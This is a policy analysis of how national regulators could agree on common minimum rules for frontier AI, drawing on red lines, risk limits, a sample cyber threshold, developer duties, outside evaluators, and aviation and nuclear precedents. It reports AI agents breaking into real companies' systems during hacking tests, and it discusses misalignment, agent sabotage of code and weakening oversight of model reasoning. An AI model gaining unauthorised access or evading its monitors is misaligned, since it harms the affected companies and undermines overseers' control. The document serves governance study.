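Some proposals go beyond safeguards and would forbid certain abilities altogether. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and listed "red lines" for AI. They proposed that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, but left them to decide what the limits should be.

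Astra shows why the wording of a red line matters. OpenAI reports that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On a literal reading, a model with this ability has crossed the Beijing scientists' line on cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company released Astra broadly, with stronger safeguards, two days after announcing that it was Critical. The release broke the line if the line concerns what a model is able to do, but if it concerns what users can get the model to do, whether the release broke it depends on how well the safeguards work.

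There are good arguments for both versions. A limit on ability still protects people if a thief steals the model and removes its safeguards. But defenders need similar abilities to find flaws before attackers do. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix. A ban on the ability would also have prevented this work.

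Other proposals set the red line by compute, which is easy to apply but arbitrary. Scholefield and colleagues describe one that would ban all models above 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP. By the estimate above, it would have banned Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone has been able to download since July 2024. Another proposal would forbid development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate controls exist, but negotiators would have to decide what level of risk is unacceptable and which controls are adequate.

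Governments would also have to agree on who must prove what, and Scholefield and colleagues describe two positions. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests whose results would persuade almost anyone. His example is a controlled trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence that their models are safe.

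The difference matters most in doubtful cases. Righetti points out that if a model can't answer questions about biology, it probably can't help make a weapon, but a model that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. If a model answers them well and nobody has run the trial, it stays on sale under his approach but off the market under Miotti and Wasil's. Two regulators with the same red line but different burdens of proof could not safely recognise each other's decisions.

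A red line also has to specify what happens when a model crosses it. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that Hassabis's proposed standards body, which would evaluate whether models are dangerous, has no plan for what to do if they are.

### Limits on risk

Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. It can be measured as expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its cost, added up over all outcomes. If a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that costs $1 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A model that is certain to cause $1 billion of ordinary fraud each year has the same expected harm, but most governments would be far more worried about the first. Regulators in other industries therefore often limit how frequently severe events may occur.

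According to Koessler and colleagues, limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some of this variation reflects what each limit covers. American space regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the previous total of 90 in a million, even though it is more than three times as high as each of the old limits.

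A risk limit also depends on the period and area it covers. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators measure it per year that a reactor runs. American nuclear regulators consider people within one mile of a plant for one limit and within 50 miles for another. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit for AI might have to cover the whole world, because a cyberattack can hit any system. They also consider a one-year period, but point out that it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

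Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. A single plane would need more than 100,000 years to fly that many hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Nuclear engineers use similar calculations.

This method is much harder to apply to deliberate misuse. Unlike a mechanical fault, a person who gets past a model's refusals will then try to get past its monitoring. There is also little data on past AI incidents, and Koessler and colleagues note that no one party has all the relevant information. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might want to use them for an attack.

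If these problems could be solved, a limit on risk would be the best of the three measures for mutual recognition. It uses the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it lets each developer choose its own safeguards. A foreign regulator would need to know only whether the remaining risk was low enough. The limit also has to be set before the results come in, which makes it harder for a company to declare whatever it finds acceptable.

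Suppose two regulators agree that a model may add at most $100 million a year in expected damage from attacks on power companies, but experts can narrow the main quantities only to a tenfold range.

| Quantity | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year with the model's help | 10 | 100 |
| Extra successful attacks per attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 billion | $1 billion |
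| **Expected damage per year** | **$10 million** | **$1 billion** |

The high estimate is a hundred times the low one, and the limit lies between them. The evidence would therefore allow one regulator to settle on $30 million and approve the model, and the other to settle on $300 million and reject it.

More precise wording wouldn't help. If the developer added safeguards that halved the risk, the range would be $5 million to $500 million, and the regulators could still disagree. The risk would have to fall tenfold before the whole range was within the limit. With this much uncertainty, models with middle estimates of $15 million and $750 million could each be on either side of the limit, although the second is 50 times as dangerous.

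The regulators could agree to use the high estimate, which would settle the disagreement in favour of caution. This would reward developers for collecting better data, but also for understating their uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about separate steps, such as obtaining a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor can easily push the overall estimate towards a convenient answer.

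### Using risk to set capability thresholds

To avoid this problem, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then works out how a model could lead to harm and estimates the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without safeguards. That level becomes the threshold. Developers can then test for the capability instead of estimating the risk again for every decision.

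In the example above, the regulators might conclude that risk becomes unacceptable around the point where a model can break into a well-protected network without human help. That estimate could be far off, but they would all be using the same threshold, and a developer would know what to test for. American nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to help decide which new requirements to impose on power plants.

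For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate is high, a company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. They also argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears that risk.

Later work has gone in two directions. The 2026 proposal by Anterola and colleagues is close to this advice, since it combines estimates of damage with a test of hacking ability. Anthropic has instead moved away from fixed levels. It says in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks developers to make "a strong argument" that their models are safe. This allows for new evidence, but Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".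 That is a serious weakness for a regulator deciding whether to accept a foreign approval, because the approval would rest on someone's judgment of an argument rather than on a test result that can be compared with a fixed limit.

### A common cyber threshold, as an illustration

Cyberattacks are a good subject for a first common threshold because testers can see whether a model has taken over a computer. The danger is also pressing enough that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, chose it for its first guidance on a single kind of risk, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

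The wording below fills in all seven elements of a threshold. It is only an illustration, and the values are invented.

| Element | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and any other model that matches one of these on an agreed hacking test, whether the developer sells it, publishes its weights or only uses it internally. A company that modifies a model is responsible for the new version |
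| Harm in view | Attacks that shut down essential services or cause more than $1 billion in damage within a year, whether or not a person directs each step |
| Quantity | How many of 20 well-protected systems the model can take over without human help |
| Procedure | Testers turn safeguards off and use up-to-date systems that the model has not seen. The model gets 10 attempts at each, with at least 100 million tokens per attempt. One success is enough for a system to count |
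| Limit and margin | A model that takes over two or more systems is over the line. If it takes over one, testers try 20 new systems, and any success puts it over. Otherwise it is below the line for six months |
| Duty | The developer must have the agreed safeguards in place before release or wide internal use |
| Proof | A signed report, full test records for the regulator and a repeat of the test by an approved outside laboratory |

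Unlike the American states' definition, this definition of harm covers many small attacks, not just a single large one, and also covers attacks that people direct. The test doesn't depend on what competitors have released, so improvements in other models can't raise the threshold.

Astra would probably cross this line, since OpenAI's experts saw it defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The line is therefore closer to OpenAI's Critical level than to High. OpenAI has treated models as High since February 2026, so regulators that adopted only this line would demand less than a leading developer already demands of itself. They would need a second, lower line, perhaps with ordinary company networks as the targets.

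A model that can take control of 5% of systems like those in the test has about a 51% chance of being classed as over the line. The test is much more reliable away from the limit. A model that can take control of 1% of such systems has about a 5% chance of being classed as over the line, and one that can take control of 20% has about a 99% chance. Testing on more systems would narrow the range where the result is doubtful, but a full set of attempts could already use 20 billion tokens.

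The wording also doesn't say what the developer must do during the second round of tests. OpenAI faced this situation with Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. It announced that Astra was Critical 25 days later. A common threshold should likewise require developers to treat a model that may be over the line as if it were, until the tests are finished.

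If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its refusals and train it further on hacking. The test already turns safeguards off, but testers would also have to train the model on hacking, or they would be measuring a weaker model than the one attackers will use. The rule that holds people responsible for models they modify is of little use against an anonymous criminal.

The six-month limit doesn't work for open weights either. If testers find a better method in the seventh month and the model turns out to be over the line, the developer can't withdraw it. Regulators could apply a stricter threshold before publication, so that a single success puts the model over the line. The developer could then publish such a model only with safeguards that users can't remove, and possibly nobody knows how to build those. In practice this would often amount to a ban on publishing, and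 governments that value open models for research and competition would probably resist it.

The threshold covers a model that only its developer uses, but "wide internal use" is too vague. One regulator might take it to mean use by 1,000 employees, and another might take it to mean a single agent with access to the whole company. It would be better to apply the duty before the model can reach the internet or the developer's important systems.

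More seriously, the test itself can cause harm. In an incident that OpenAI describes, agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A duty that began only after the test result would have come too late. Developers should therefore have to isolate every model above the compute trigger from the start, before anyone knows how capable it is. They would also have to tell the regulator when they begin training one, because otherwise nobody outside the company might know the model existed.

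## What developers must have in place once the line is crossed

The illustrative cyber threshold requires "the agreed safeguards" before release but doesn't list them. A regulator could require a developer to write and follow a safety framework. It could also require the framework to be good enough, which is much harder to define and check.

### Having a framework and having a good one

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made this distinction central to its August 2026 proposal for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The proposal separates "compliance assurance", which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from "adequacy assurance", which checks whether the framework meets minimum federal standards.

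Suppose one company promises that two people will approve every copy of its model's weights, while another promises only "appropriate" security. If an engineer at the first company makes a copy alone, the company has broken its framework and a state could fine it. At the second company, any engineer can copy the weights at any time, and the company has arguably kept its promise, so only the company with the better security would fail a compliance check.

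If a British or Japanese regulator recognised one of the American state laws, it would accept whatever each developer had chosen to promise. It would also accept later changes, which developers can take up to 30 days to publish.

The state laws do not require a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that no existing law does, which is too sweeping for Europe because the Code of Practice includes a duty to hold back models with unacceptable risk. A foreign regulator that recognised the Code would still depend on the AI Office to challenge developers' views of what risk is acceptable.

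ARI would let accredited private firms take over some compliance checks but never judge adequacy, which it considers a matter of public policy. The same division makes sense between countries. A regulator can rely on a foreign checker's competence to confirm compliance, but if it accepts a foreign finding of adequacy, it adopts another government's view of how much protection is enough.

### How developers have changed their promises

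ARI reports that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years, but it doesn't list the episodes. The best-documented ones involve Anthropic, perhaps partly because the company publishes so much about its policies.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a more flexible policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since the company can change it at any time. By August, Anthropic had revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). A regulator comparing the company's February and August reports would have to allow for this change, though it didn't necessarily weaken the thresholds.

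Anthropic also wrote a "frontier compliance framework". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the argument of Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this framework is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. If he is right, a company can leave its ambitious promises out of the document that is legally enforceable, and a foreign regulator that recognised the law could rely only on the enforceable document.

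A developer can also keep a threshold's wording and dispute whether it has been met. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In early November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model had not triggered the threshold. thezvi argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company could not be confident of this given METR's estimate.

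Anthropic's decision is partly defensible, because the central estimate is just below two and concerns a different internal model, though one of similar ability. But the range extends well above two. A rule that applies once the evidence shows a doubling would probably not cover the model, while one that applies until the developer has ruled out a doubling would.

In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the new policy and the separate framework as necessary for flexibility, and pointed to costly decisions the company had made. It had its first Mythos-class models in February but delayed their general release until June so that selected partners could strengthen their cyber defences first. It also keeps its biology filters so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against it.

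These are good reasons not to infer weak safety practices from weak wording. But a foreign regulator needs a duty that will still apply next year, when the company may have a new chief executive or be further behind its competitors.

### Six minimum duties

A minimum duty is checkable if it describes something an outsider can observe. The wording and numbers below are invented.

| Duty | Illustrative minimum |
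|---|---|
| Protect the weights | No one person can copy the weights off the servers that hold them, and those servers can send out at most 10 gigabytes a day. An outside team tries to steal the weights every year |
| Prevent misuse | Safeguards screen every request. The developer sends 500 harmful test requests a day through randomly chosen routes and closes any gap within 24 hours |
| Limit internal use | No agent gets internet access or control of security systems until the developer has finished testing the model. People review at least 5% of the changes that agents make to the company's code |
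| Halt a model | The developer can stop every copy it runs within 15 minutes and proves this in a drill every three months |
| Respond to incidents | The developer keeps all test records for two years, searches them after any serious incident and tells the victims within 72 hours |
| Justify the remaining risk | A written case lists each claim, the evidence for it and what would disprove it. An outside reviewer assesses the case, which expires after six months |

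A thief copying 10 gigabytes a day would need 200 days to steal two terabytes of model weights. Compressing the weights would shorten this, so engineers would have to estimate how far a thief could compress them. Regulators would also have to decide which thieves the company must stop. According to thezvi, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect weights against insiders, including the chief executive. This standard is demanding because a chief executive can normally order staff to change the security rules.

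**Misuse.** In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosures, notes that the gap lasted eleven months without Anthropic noticing. Daily test requests could find such gaps much sooner. If a gap affects 1% of routes, 500 randomly routed test requests have a 99% chance of reaching it on the first day, as long as they use the same routes as customers.

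How strict the filters should be is a matter of judgement. Amodei explains that filters which miss very few dangerous biology requests also block many legitimate ones. A country with a large biomedical industry might accept a slightly higher risk to avoid this.

**Internal use.** ARI would have developers report how much of their computing power goes to autonomous AI research and what share of the resulting work people examine. The share alone may not show how thorough the review is. If agents make 10,000 changes a day, a 5% review covers 500. Ten reviewers would have less than ten minutes for each, which may not be enough to spot deliberate sabotage. ARI therefore also covers whether the volume and speed of the work still allow a person to assess it properly.

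**Halting.** A company that can stop its model in a drill may not do so when stopping is expensive. ARI wants developers to write the conditions for stopping into their frameworks in advance. Development or deployment would stop during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. In an emergency, senior officials could order a halt themselves, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court could uphold the order only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

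Regulators would also have to agree on which countries' users such an order covers. If an American official halts a model that Canadian hospitals rely on, Canadian regulators will want a say in how quickly the service ends.

**Incidents.** On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and missed some that also involved internet access. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

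Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. If a reporting deadline started at discovery, it would have begun for the fourth incident about seven months after the incident happened. The duty to search can therefore matter more than the length of the deadline, and regulators should not let the developer alone decide how widely to search.

Regulators can borrow from older industries to assess the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford University's AI governance initiative, compared five companies' safety frameworks with risk standards from ISO, the international standards body. The frameworks were specific about dangers and safeguards, but rarely explained why a threshold was set at a particular level or how a test result translated into the likelihood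 and severity of harm. Companies following the ISO standards would give these explanations and, under one of the standards, would evaluate risk both before and after applying safeguards.

The standards have weaknesses too. ISO normally reviews them only every five years, and they were written for narrower products than frontier models. They specify what a developer's case must explain but don't define how much risk from a frontier model is acceptable.

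Anthropic's August report shows that even a detailed case leaves much room for judgement. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. One is that unknown, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Another is that the company is "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from it.

Suppose one regulator takes these phrases to mean a 1% chance that such misalignment exists and a 70% chance that mitigation works. The chance that the misalignment exists and mitigation fails is then 0.3%. If another regulator takes them to mean 5% and 55%, the chance is 2.25%, more than seven times as high. A common minimum could expose this disagreement by requiring developers to use numbers, though regulators would still have to decide whether to believe them.

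### Who could stop a release

OpenAI and Anthropic published blueprints for federal law eight days apart in June 2026. They disagree on whether anyone outside the company developing a model should be able to block it.

| Proposal | What outsiders check | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Whether the framework is adequate and the developer follows it | Yes, the government can, subject to court review |
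| OpenAI | The model and its safeguards before release, and the developer's compliance every year | No |
| Anthropic | Whether the model passes required tests | Yes, the government can block or reverse a deployment |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Whether the company keeps its commitments, and how it trains its models | The commitment gives them no such power |

OpenAI would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation before public release. The centre could recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

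In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause analysis for the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) points out that this requirement is weakest when the centre is busiest. If three companies submit models in the same week and the centre has time for two, the third can lawfully release its model untested. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. She accepts that OpenAI's design avoids making one government body a censor and that this is a legitimate aim, but argues that publishing a warning doesn't prevent the harm and that liability comes too late to undo a catastrophe.

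A foreign regulator would therefore learn little about a model's safety from a completed federal process. The model might have done well in testing, done badly and gone on sale anyway, or never been tested.

Anthropic's blueprint proposes regulation similar to aviation's, in which the government can block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests. This would make an approval much more informative. But the usefulness of this power also depends on how much evidence the government needs to use it. Anthropic later gave Congress a draft bill that, in Calvin's reading, set an enormously high bar for blocking a company's models. Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

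The two companies' blueprints mainly concern finished models. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. He called this the key step in verifying any promise to control the pace of development.

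Such a promise could take the form of capability checkpoints. A developer whose model reached a certain level during training would have to show that its safeguards were ready before going further. Embedded evaluators could see the model reach that level months before it was tested for release. But they would still be checking the company against its own commitments, so someone outside the company would have to set the capability levels and required safeguards for the checkpoints to show that the safeguards were adequate.

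ARI gives that job to a federal regulator, which would update the minimum standards on a fixed cycle. ARI also treats state law more cautiously than OpenAI, which wants a federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress does this before the federal tests exist, there could be a period with neither the state laws nor the tests. ARI's plan would recognize federal compliance one component at a time, and compliance would satisfy a state duty only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and was at least as protective.

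### Auditors

Under both OpenAI's blueprint and Illinois's law, developers hire their own auditors. ARI would send audit fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotate the auditors and limit the share of income that an auditor could receive from any one developer. This limit would need to be set carefully because the industry is so small. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, and an auditor that worked equally for all five and had no other clients would get 20% of its income from each.

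Khan argues that, with so few developers, government assessors might be quicker to set up than a private auditing industry and easier to keep independent. ARI would also start with government examiners. If enough competent private firms emerged, each developer would eventually choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between the two firms' findings would prompt a review.

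Evaluators who are both competent and independent are hard to find, because many of the people who can evaluate frontier models have worked at the companies that build them or know people who work there. METR takes no money from AI companies, but one co-author of its November work on Anthropic was offered a job by the company during the project and declined it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's rules would now require that person to withdraw from the project.

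Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because the social ties between the two organisations would disqualify an accountant and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The lack of secure authority is the more serious problem, and a legal right of access would solve it. Applying accountants' rules on social ties immediately might exclude many of the people able to do the work.

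### What METR's review could establish

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August report is a useful test case for what an outside check can establish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was correct.

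Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

A regulator that noted only the agreement would therefore learn very little about whether Anthropic met the six duties above. If the agreement rests on the model not being capable enough to do great harm, it also may not hold for the next model, whereas evidence that the safeguards work might carry over.

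The public version of Anthropic's report also made the company's monitoring look stronger than METR judged it to be after seeing examples that appeared only in the internal version. A foreign regulator with only the public report could not have discovered this.

METR's access was limited, since it relied entirely on the internal report and did not inspect Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after the company's feedback.

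Anthropic has since improved these terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Six of them have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic has given up its veto over what they publish. Anthropic can still remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

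Other evaluators have less freedom. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, there are three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. So "independently evaluated" can mean very different things even at one company. A regulator should give little weight to a favourable report if the developer could have suppressed an unfavourable one.

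In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't fully check METR's related estimate of how much AI speeds up the company's research, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence as commercially sensitive.

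Khan proposes that developers file complete, confidential reports with a regulator, and that someone rule on disputed redactions. For mutual recognition, the regulator would also need permission to share those reports with its foreign counterparts.

### Outdated rules and small firms

A common objection to fixed safeguards is that they go out of date. A rule written in 2025 might have required developers to monitor their models' written reasoning. Recent models write out less of their reasoning, so a developer could follow the rule fully and still catch less than before.

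ARI proposes reviewing the standards regularly. The regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety science improved, but could not let the public's margin of safety fall below its previous level. This is sensible in principle, but the regulator would have to measure that margin. If it couldn't, it might keep an obsolete rule because nobody could prove the replacement was as safe.

Rules that specify results usually last longer than rules that specify methods, but they can also go out of date. With the limit of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a two-terabyte model takes 200 days, but a model a tenth of that size could be stolen in 20. A limit of 0.5% of the model's size per day would be better, because the theft would take 200 days in both cases.

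Another objection is that large firms can afford these duties more easily. ARI would cover only developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would add 10% to the training costs of a company spending $100 million, but only 0.1% for one spending $10 billion. Khan compares such costs to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier, and stresses that the effect depends on where the threshold is and who pays.

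Governments could reduce the disadvantage by paying for the examinations or basing fees on revenue. Weaker safeguards for small firms would be worse, because a model stolen from a small company is just as dangerous as one stolen from a large company.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, argued when he resigned that the industry needs to look beyond specific rules and laws to its culture. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that culture matters, because determined people can get around any rule, but thinks rules and laws matter too.

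A foreign regulator can't easily inspect a company's culture, but it can insist on protection for the employees who see it every day. ARI's plan would protect those who disclose violations, and their disclosures could lead the government to examine the company.

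## How regulators agree a minimum and keep it up to date

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have written and revised common minimum standards for decades. Aviation authorities use theirs to decide whose certificates to accept. Nuclear regulators in Western Europe use theirs to find gaps in one another's rules, but each still licenses its own plants.

### Aviation certificates

When a Kenyan airliner lands in Paris, French officials accept its Kenyan certificate of airworthiness. Article 33 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, obliges them to accept a certificate from the country that registered the aircraft if the requirements behind it were "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the Convention. The same rule covers pilots' licences.

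The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes international aviation standards. Its Council adopts a new standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states disapprove within a set period. No parliament has to ratify it, so ICAO can update the minimum without renegotiating its founding treaty.

A country may depart from a standard, but under Article 38 it must tell ICAO immediately, and ICAO must tell every other member. If ICAO amends a standard, a country that does not change its own rules to match has 60 days to notify ICAO. Under Articles 39 and 40, if an aircraft fell short of an airworthiness standard when it was certified, its certificate must list the shortcomings, and it may not fly to another country without that country's permission. The country that certified it loses automatic recognition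 only for that aircraft.

Regulators could treat AI rules the same way. If a country allows 10 days for incident reports but the common minimum standard requires them within five, it would declare the difference. The other regulators would then ask its developers for a faster report and continue to accept its test results.

The Convention also deals with the "shopping and hopping" that worried Australia's Productivity Commission. Under Article 32, a country may refuse to recognise its own nationals' foreign licences for flights over its territory. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a developer based in Germany from getting a lenient approval abroad and using it at home.

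Declared differences are useful only if governments declare them honestly. ICAO has therefore audited its members since 1999, checking, among other things, whether they have adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a way to resolve the safety problems they find. Some countries also run their own checks. In May 2021 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, downgraded its rating of Mexico's aviation authority. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. The downgrade put pressure on the Mexican government without stranding passengers.

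### The 737 MAX

Article 33 concerns individual aircraft. For a new design, authorities also rely on the regulator in the manufacturer's country, usually under separate agreements. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and foreign authorities relied heavily on its work. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

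China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended its flights on 12 March. The FAA still saw no basis for grounding it on 12 March, but grounded it the next day. No foreign regulator first had to prove that the FAA had broken an agreement.

Restoring trust took much longer. The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020. EASA, which did its own design review and test flights, waited another ten weeks. Unlike the American procedures, those in Europe and Canada also let pilots disable a false stall warning that shakes the controls. China did not set its conditions for the aircraft's return until December 2021.

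Experts from nine other aviation authorities joined the FAA and NASA in reviewing how the FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. They found that Boeing's documents had not presented MCAS, a flight-control function, as a complete and integrated function, and that the FAA did not know enough about what it did. Foreign regulators who accepted the FAA's approval had therefore relied on an assessment with a gap that neither they nor the FAA had noticed.

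The power to suspend worked quickly, but regulators used it only after a second crash. Suspension is a poor substitute for finding the fault beforehand, particularly for AI, where the first serious accident could be much larger than a plane crash. The case also shows why a regulator that recognises foreign approvals needs some expertise of its own. Without its own engineers, EASA could still have grounded the aircraft, but it would have depended on the FAA's judgement of the repair.

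*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) recommended a similar balance for a planned British law. Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. To limit that power, Caputo and colleagues suggested applying the law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country.

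### How nuclear regulators compared their rules

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), founded in 1999, set out to harmonise safety requirements for existing reactors. By 2006, regulators from 17 countries had agreed on nearly 300 "reference levels" in 18 areas, including staff training, fire protection and emergency procedures. Each level is a short requirement. For example, operators must review the safety of the whole plant at least every ten years.

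Each regulator compared every reference level with its country's rules and, separately, with what happened in its power plants. It gave one of three grades:

- **A:** the country already meets the level
- **B:** there is a difference, but it is justified on safety grounds
- **C:** there is a difference, and the country should remove it

Regulators from the other countries then reviewed the grades. There were up to about 10,000 of them, because each of the 17 countries had two grades for each of nearly 300 levels. Each regulator wrote a plan to remove its own Cs by 2010.

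One set of grades measures a jurisdiction's law and the other measures its practice. If the reference level for AI required outside experts to test every frontier model before release, California would get a C for its law, which requires no outside test. It might still get an A for practice if all its large developers arranged such tests anyway. But a foreign regulator that relied on the practice would have no protection if a developer stopped.

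The EU's Code of Practice would be harder to grade, because it has two exceptions to its rule on outside evaluators. Reviewers might give a B to the exception for models at least as safe as one that has already passed, since there is a safety reason for it. The exception for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator looks more like a C, because a shortage of evaluators explains the lack of outside testing but doesn't make the model any safer.

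WENRA revised its levels in 2014, after the Fukushima accident, and added natural hazards as a nineteenth area. It published another revision in 2021. EU law also requires governments to organise a peer review of a chosen nuclear safety topic at least every six years. The first began in 2017 and covered how operators manage ageing reactors.

WENRA cannot enforce its levels, which bind operators only once national regulators adopt them. A French licence also does not allow anyone to run a reactor in Sweden. WENRA's method is therefore good evidence that regulators can write and compare detailed minimums, but the evidence that they would then rely on one another comes from aviation.

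### Putting the two methods together

Between them, the aviation and nuclear regulators follow six steps. The last column gives an invented version for frontier AI.

| Step | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the components | Subjects such as airworthiness and crew licences | 18 areas, later 19 | Evaluation, security of model weights, incident reports and so on |
| Write the minimum | ICAO standards | Nearly 300 reference levels at first | About 30 levels, each with all seven elements of a threshold |
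| Benchmark each regime | Governments declare differences | Two grades per level, for rules and for practice | The same two grades |
| Review peers | ICAO audits | Regulators review one another's grades | Foreign staff watch tests and repeat a sample |
| Allow suspension | Regulators can ground aircraft or limit new routes | No mutual recognition to suspend | One component at a time, and immediately in an emergency |
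| Set revision dates | The Council can amend standards at any time | Periodic revisions, one of them after a major accident | Test settings every six months, duties every two years |

Six regulators with 30 levels would have to give 360 grades, which is manageable. Writing the levels would take much longer. The nuclear regulators could draw on decades of standards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the members of the network of AI institutes have only begun to agree on how to run tests.

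Suppose, as before, that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If regulators revised a compute trigger every five years, as ISO normally does with its standards, the trigger would be 243 times too high by the end of each period. It would be three times too high with yearly revision, and about 1.7 times too high with revision every six months.

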